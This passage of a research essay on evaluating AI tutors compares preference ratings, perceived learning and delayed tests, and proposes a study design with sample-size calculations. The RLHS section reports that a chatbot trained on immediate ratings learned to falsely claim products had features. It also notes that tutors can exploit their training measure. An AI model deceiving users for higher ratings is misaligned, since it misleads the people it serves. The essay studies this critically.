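The researchers attribute an answer of 81.78 to a person who forgot to round it to 82, but the person may have been following the plan correctly. One of the study's questions asks for the average percentage of popcorn kernels that popped in three bags, where the percentages were 80, 84 and 82. Their average is exactly 82, without rounding. But one of the two plans was to divide the total number of popped kernels by the total number of kernels, which gives 81.78. If this was the question, following the plan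 produced a slightly different quantity that happens to round to the right answer.

### Success with help and success without it

A plan that reduces a problem to trivial steps could score high on usefulness in Planorama but teach the user nothing. Similarly, GPT Base raised students' practice scores in the Turkish school but lowered their exam scores.

People's accuracy and speed improved as they answered more questions, and the researchers take this as a sign that they became better at solving problems with plans. The improvement could also come from getting used to the website. More skilled people may also have stayed longer, since those with higher estimated skill tended to answer more questions. The study had no test without plans that could separate these explanations from learning.

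Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, came closer to measuring learning. In their experiment, 118 people talked with a language model about strategies for solving a problem, then had to implement a solution on their own, so the model could help only through what they had understood and remembered. People tended to get better results after working with models that scored higher on standard benchmarks, but there were significant exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers need to train for directly.

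This is a stricter test than Planorama's because people do the work after the help has ended. It still doesn't show that they could solve a different problem, since someone can carry out a strategy they have just discussed without being able to devise the next one. It also shows that benchmark scores, like preferences, are a doubtful substitute for measuring what people can do, because a developer who picked a model by its scores would sometimes pick one that explains its reasoning poorly.

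### Judging before and after use

People in Planorama judged the plans before using either, and they might have judged better afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much difference knowing the outcome makes. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot from the same model, with another language model acting as the customer. One version learned from judgements made straight after the conversation, and the other from judgements made after the simulated customer had seen how the purchase turned out.

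Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. They rated their satisfaction after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return it, which the researchers counted as regret:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements after the outcome |
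|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In simulated conversations, Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate judgements had taught a chatbot to claim that products had features they lacked. People at first rated this chatbot almost the same as a second version, although it led them to much worse purchases. Once they knew the outcome, their ratings of the two differed clearly. However, these buyers had learned a plain fact about the product, whereas someone who has just solved a problem with one plan does not know how they would have done with the other.

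Using an assistant may therefore not be enough to judge it well. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks. Most of the programmers had help from a language model. Those without AI spent 400 seconds per task. Those using CodeLlama-34b, a coding model from Meta, spent about 64 seconds less, while those using the smaller CodeLlama-7b spent about 10 seconds more. Yet programmers rated the larger model's helpfulness at 3.3 out of 10 and the smaller one's at 4.2. They complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow.

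Mozannar and colleagues report that programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance, but that result depends heavily on CodeLlama-34b. Programmers saved the most time with GPT-3.5, rated it above both CodeLlama models, and accepted its suggestions most often. Each condition had only about 25 to 35 people, too few to rank models reliably when the differences are small.

Ratings and results agreed in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with different kinds of AI support. They got 72.5% right with explanations written by a language model, 55.5% with explanations by experts and 48.5% with only the AI's predicted answer. People also rated the language model's explanations best for understanding, clarity and trust. Its lead of 17 percentage points over the expert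 explanations is easier to notice than the differences between most pairs of plans in Planorama, where both plans usually led to the right answer and the better one might save only a few seconds or prevent one careless slip.

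## How to build an evaluation that records both judgements

None of the comparisons of AI assistants described so far asked people which assistant they preferred and which had taught them more, then tested the same people without help days later. A study that did all three would need two sessions a week apart and, according to the calculations below, about 800 people.

### What tutoring studies measure now

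In their audit of 88 tutoring studies, published in October 2026, Adak and colleagues also sorted the studies by the strongest evidence each gave about learners:

| Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Whether a reply or a component of the tutor works | 12 |
| How well the tutor teaches, as rated by people or models | 49 |
| What learners do during or after the session | 17 |
| Measured learning | 9 |
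| Learning that lasts or carries over to new material | 1 |

Some of the studies only set out to model students or build an evaluation tool, so, as Adak and colleagues point out, these counts are not failure rates. Even among the 62 studies whose tutor followed an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 measured human learning. The search ended on 31 August 2026, so the audit excludes later work such as *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026).

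Researchers who do test their systems on real students often rely on surveys. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten such papers from ACL, a leading association for language technology research. Nine of them used satisfaction surveys and self-reported learning.

The same University of Sydney researchers analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations between students and AI assistants. In 400, students used tools that guided them with questions, hints or practice. The other 100 came from a computer science course with an unrestricted assistant. GPT-5 scored each message for whether the student was exploring the subject or seeking an answer. Students mainly sought answers in 92% of conversations with the unrestricted assistant and 66.5% of those with the guided tools. Yet the unrestricted assistant scored slightly higher on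 conversational engagement, so a developer who tracked only engagement would have thought it was the better teacher.

Kobler and colleagues also examined 100 conversations in which students had rated ChatGPT's help with English writing. Satisfaction had a correlation of −0.02 with how exploratory the students' messages were. With a sample of 100, the true correlation could be as large as about 0.2 in either direction, but satisfaction was still a poor guide to how students were using the assistant.

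None of this measured learning, and students can learn from an answer they asked for. The courses also differed in ways other than their assistants. One of the guided tools was for practising past exam questions, and its conversations scored lowest for exploration even though students used it as intended. According to the paper's abstract, students often pasted in assignment questions, but the human raters saw no dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they checked.

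### Two topics and a test a week later

In the proposed study, each participant learns one topic with assistant A and another with assistant B. The topics should be new to most participants and about equally hard, such as conditional probability and sampling error. The researcher randomly decides which assistant goes with which topic and which comes first. Participants then answer the preference and perceived-learning questions, and return a week later to take a test without any AI on both topics.

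Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, used a similar test with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. Each student practised one of two mathematics topics, with or without an AI tutor, and answered questions on both a week later. Among students who had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on material from the first exercise they had practised, but had essentially no advantage on the equivalent material they had not practised. The gain was only marginally significant, but its absence on the unpractised material makes it less likely that the AI group was simply better at mathematics. In a study of two assistants, a few questions on a third topic that nobody studied would show whether either assistant taught anything.

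The test has to be taken without AI because AI help can improve the work people do with it but weaken their later work without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI raised performance in mathematics and reading but reduced persistence and performance on later tasks without it. The opposite can also happen. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports that in the Middlebury trial, access to AI hardly changed the quality of the essays students wrote with it. When the same students wrote without AI a week later, their essays had better style and relevance than the comparison group's. The delayed test should therefore include an open-ended task as well as short questions.

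Using two topics can raise the agreement rate for reasons unrelated to the assistants, because someone who enjoys probability may answer both questions with whichever assistant taught it. Randomisation keeps this effect from favouring A or B but does not remove it. The researcher can ask people which topic they found more interesting, then check whether agreement is lower among those who had no favourite.

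### Asking the two questions

The evaluation can simply ask "Overall, which assistant did you prefer?" and "Which assistant taught you more?" Both questions should offer the same four answers (the first assistant, the second, "about the same" and "neither"), because an option missing from one question could lower the agreement rate.

Each question should have its own screen, participants should not be able to go back, and a random half of them should see the learning question first. If people mostly repeat their first answer, the totals for each question will depend on which one came first. The first answers also give an estimate of the totals for each question that the other question cannot have affected.

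Evaluators can also repeat the preference question a week later, before the test. If only 80% of people give the same answer twice, 75% agreement between preference and perceived learning is about as high as anyone could expect. The share who repeat their answer is a rough guide to how consistent people are, because they can change their minds in a week for good reasons.

### Blinding and time

Participants should not know which company made each assistant, and both assistants should appear in the same interface and reply at similar speeds. Labels can affect how people write to an assistant as well as how they rate it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes work by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students judged feedback differently once they knew whether a person or an AI had written it. In the paper's own interviews, some students said they wrote more casually to a tutor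 they believed was human, and more bluntly to an AI. Brand names may have weaker effects, but hiding them takes little effort. Some people will recognise an assistant by its style, so the researcher should ask participants to guess at the end and check whether the results hold without those who guessed correctly.

For the main comparison, giving each assistant equal time is better than giving each an equal number of turns, because time is what the learner gives up. Equal turns also favour assistants that write long replies, as GPT-4o mini did in the study by Molnar and colleagues. Half an hour per assistant would give one that asks questions time to reach its advice, and people could stop early if they felt finished.

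People given equal time may still cover different amounts of material. In the Tennessee trial, students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and completed about one fewer question in the first exercise, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. Oreopoulos and colleagues could see this trade-off only because their platform logged every attempt, so a comparison of two assistants should log them too.

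A single session may give the wrong impression. In the robotics course that Brender and colleagues studied, students with the questioning tutor made larger gains in the third session but rated their tutor lower for learning than the other group rated theirs. Later, when everyone could use an ordinary chatbot for a project, 13 of the 29 students who had used the questioning tutor mainly asked questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group. A research team with enough money should run several sessions and ask both questions after the first and the last.

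### How many people to recruit

To estimate an agreement rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

people. The calculation assumes a true rate of 50%, which is the hardest case.

Finding out whether people's answers shift towards one assistant takes a different calculation, because only the people who switch count in McNemar's test. Suppose they split 60 to 40. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, the study needs

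$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 194$$

such people. If 60% of participants switch, that means recruiting about 323.

The true share may be much lower. Only 24% of the TeachingCoach instructors named a different chatbot for each judgement, and at that rate the study would need about 800 people.

The delayed test compares each person's two scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the number of people required is 7.84 divided by the square of the difference in standard deviations:

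| Aim | People needed |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate to within 5 points | 384 |
| A 60 to 40 split, if 60% switch | 323 |
| A 60 to 40 split, if 24% switch | 795 |
| A test difference of 0.2 standard deviations | 196 |
| A test difference of 0.1 standard deviations | 784 |

Two good assistants may well differ by only 0.1 standard deviations, so 800 people is a sensible target for the test too. A sample that size also reduces the margin of error on the agreement rate to 3.5 points. If one person in five fails to return for the test, the researcher would need to recruit 1,000. The TeachingCoach study had only 39 people. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), which analyses the study's conversation logs, reports that this sample gave good power only for differences of half a standard deviation or more.

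For the analysis, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a small change to the coin-toss calculation. The usual version is too cautious in small samples, so it misses real differences. Their *mid-p* version subtracts the probability of the exact split that occurred, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 simulated situations. For the TeachingCoach instructors who switched, this lowers the figure from 11% to 6.5%, still above the usual 5% threshold.

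### Publishing the whole table

The study report should include the full cross-tabulation, with separate rows and columns for "about the same" and "neither", and a version of the table for each question order. Readers can then calculate kappa using whichever treatment of ties they prefer.

The evaluation should also report the average difference between the two test scores for each cell of the table. Among people who preferred A, the researcher can then compare those who said they learned more from A with those who said they learned more from B. If the second group did relatively better on the topic they studied with B, their answers to the learning question contained information that their preferences did not. If the two groups' score differences are similar, the answers reflected how people felt about the session and little about what they had learned.

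### Finding what drives each judgement

Comparing two commercial assistants shows which one people prefer but not why, because the assistants differ in too many ways. A researcher can instead run one model with two sets of instructions that differ in a single feature, such as whether the model asks a question before explaining. The instructions should also hold constant anything that tends to change with that feature. For example, assistants that ask questions tend to write shorter replies, so both sets should specify the same length.

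*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) uses data of this kind. Japanese high-school students answered biology questions and received feedback from a language model. The basic version gave an indirect hint, and five others each added one element, such as key terms, concrete steps or praise. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences in the students' ratings are due to the added element.

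Varying several features independently is more efficient. Three features with two settings each make eight versions, and every participant helps to estimate the effect of all three. The researcher then fits the same regression twice, once to each judgement:

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}$$

Each *d* is the difference between the assistants on one feature, and each *b* is the weight people give that feature. Suppose that asking a question first has an odds ratio of 0.8 for preference and 1.3 for perceived learning. If the assistants were otherwise evenly matched, the one that asks first would win 44% of preference judgements and 57% of learning judgements. To conclude that the weights differ, the researcher has to test the difference between them directly, allowing for the fact that each person gave both answers. It is not enough that one weight is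 statistically significant and the other is not. Researchers can also run the same regression on existing conversations, but it can then find only correlations.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Asking people why they chose an assistant would be much simpler. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested how far such answers can be trusted. Fifty people who regularly handle work email saw pairs of invented situations and chose the one in which they would rather have AI draft a reply. The situations varied in how urgent the email was, how much effort the reply would take, how important the sender was and whether the request was routine. Afterwards, the participants ranked these four factors.

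Participants ranked urgency first, at an average of 2.06, and effort second, at 2.18. But urgency had almost no correlation with their choices, while effort had a correlation of 0.60. Urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66% of their reflections at the end.

Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices. Weights based on people's rankings got 57.7% right, less than the 58.9% for weighting all four factors equally. Weights based on actual choices got 61.3%, but this overstates their accuracy because they were derived from the same choices they were used to predict. The researchers also overstate their result when they describe a complete inversion of preferences, since people ranked effort almost level with urgency. With only 16 situations, the true correlation between urgency and choice could still be as high as about 0.5. People seemed to want help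 with urgent routine emails more than with urgent unusual ones, so urgency may matter in some cases even if its effects cancel out on average.

The study still gives good reason to doubt people's explanations of why they like an assistant. In the trial across 19 universities, 1,414 students said what they had liked about their course's AI tools. A third mentioned better recall, comprehension or problem solving, and 14.5% mentioned saving time. People may favour reasons that sound respectable, as Lai and colleagues suggest for email, and "it helped me understand" sounds better than "it was quick". Such comments are useful for deciding which features to vary in an experiment.

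### Language models as stand-in learners

Recruiting 800 people twice is expensive, so developers would like a language model to predict what learners will say. Furuhashi and colleagues tested six models against 4,478 evaluations by 321 of the Japanese students, who had rated feedback on six criteria.

When the researchers averaged ratings by type of feedback and criterion, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the students', and the smallest model's had a correlation of 0.06. Adding students' personality traits raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.71 for one Gemini model and cut it from 0.53 to 0.10 for another. Correlations with individual students' ratings were mostly around 0.1. Showing a model six of the student's other ratings helped, but the best correlation was 0.48. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from students rating inconsistently on a three-point scale.

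The models also tended to overestimate students' ratings. When GPT-5's average differed from the students' by a point or more, it was always higher, most often for feedback that tried to cover everything. The six models shared the most overestimates on "new knowledge", the closest of the six criteria to perceived learning. A developer who relied on these models would probably conclude that long, complete explanations teach students more than students report.

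*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) reports a more encouraging figure. A language model played students described in written profiles and chose between tutors' answers in different styles. It agreed with two of the researchers on 74% and 73% of 204 comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 69.6%. But the researchers were also guessing what an imaginary student would like, so the result shows that the model infers preferences from a profile about as people do, but not whether real students with that profile would choose the same answers.

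Perceived learning is probably harder to simulate with a model than preference is. A subject such as sampling error has usually appeared many times in the model's training data, so the model's judgement of an explanation cannot show what the explanation added. Simulated judges can help catch confusing instructions before a study begins. Before using them for anything else, a developer should fit them to half of the participants and check whether they reproduce the other half's cross-tabulation of preference and perceived learning, especially the share of people who preferred one assistant but said they learned from the other.

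### When the measures conflict

Suppose A leads B by 0.4 on preference, measured on the Bradley–Terry scale, and B leads A by 0.2 on perceived learning. If a leaderboard combines the two, giving preference a weight of *w* and perceived learning the rest, A comes first whenever 0.4*w* is greater than 0.2(1 − *w*), which means any weight above one third. The data cannot determine the right weight, so a combined ranking hides a decision about how much each judgement matters. Separate rankings leave that decision to the reader. The leaderboard should label perceived learning as self-reported and show test results in a separate column.

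An evaluation could also weight the measures by what the user wants. A website could ask visitors whether they are trying to get something done or to learn, then rank assistants separately for each purpose. This would make the votes easier to interpret, though people's purposes can change during a conversation.

Some developers have trained on a combined score, for mnemonics and for mathematics tutoring, which weights the two judgements the same way for every user. They could instead record each annotator's purpose along with the judgement, so that the assistant learns to answer directly when someone wants an answer and to guide when someone wants to learn. Adak and colleagues warn that tutors can learn to exploit whatever measure they are trained on, so developers should keep the delayed test out of training and use it as an independent check.

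### Whether to give people what they prefer

Many people who use an assistant want an answer rather than a lesson. Someone filling in a tax form late at night knows what they need better than the developer does, and an assistant that quizzes them about allowances overrides a reasonable choice for their own supposed good. Students can also have good reasons for wanting just the answer. Kobler and colleagues acknowledge that seeking answers may be a rational response to pressure, and that they did not ask students for their reasons.

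Another practical reason to follow preferences is that a tutor can teach students very little if they avoid it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Although 96% of the students tried it, the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Students' gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

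These are good arguments against forcing lessons on people, but measuring learning does not do that. Some people prefer an assistant because they believe it teaches them well. If tests show that it doesn't, telling them helps them get what they wanted.

People's preferences also depend on when they are asked. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3.0% of 330 students wanted an AI tutor to give them the correct answer directly, and 54.9% wrote that it should never do so. The students in the Sydney analysis mostly sought answers, particularly when nothing restricted them. They were different students, and the survey answers may partly reflect what students think they ought to say. But people often want one thing when planning to study and another the night before a deadline, and a vote at the end of a conversation records only the later preference. The survey doesn't support constant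 questioning either, since only 13.9% wanted the tutor to ask what they had not understood.

Which judgement takes priority should depend on the setting. A general assistant should answer people who want an answer and make guided help easy to choose. If a school buys a tutor so that pupils can eventually do algebra alone, it has good reason to rank tutors by the delayed test, as long as it also checks that pupils keep using the one it picks.
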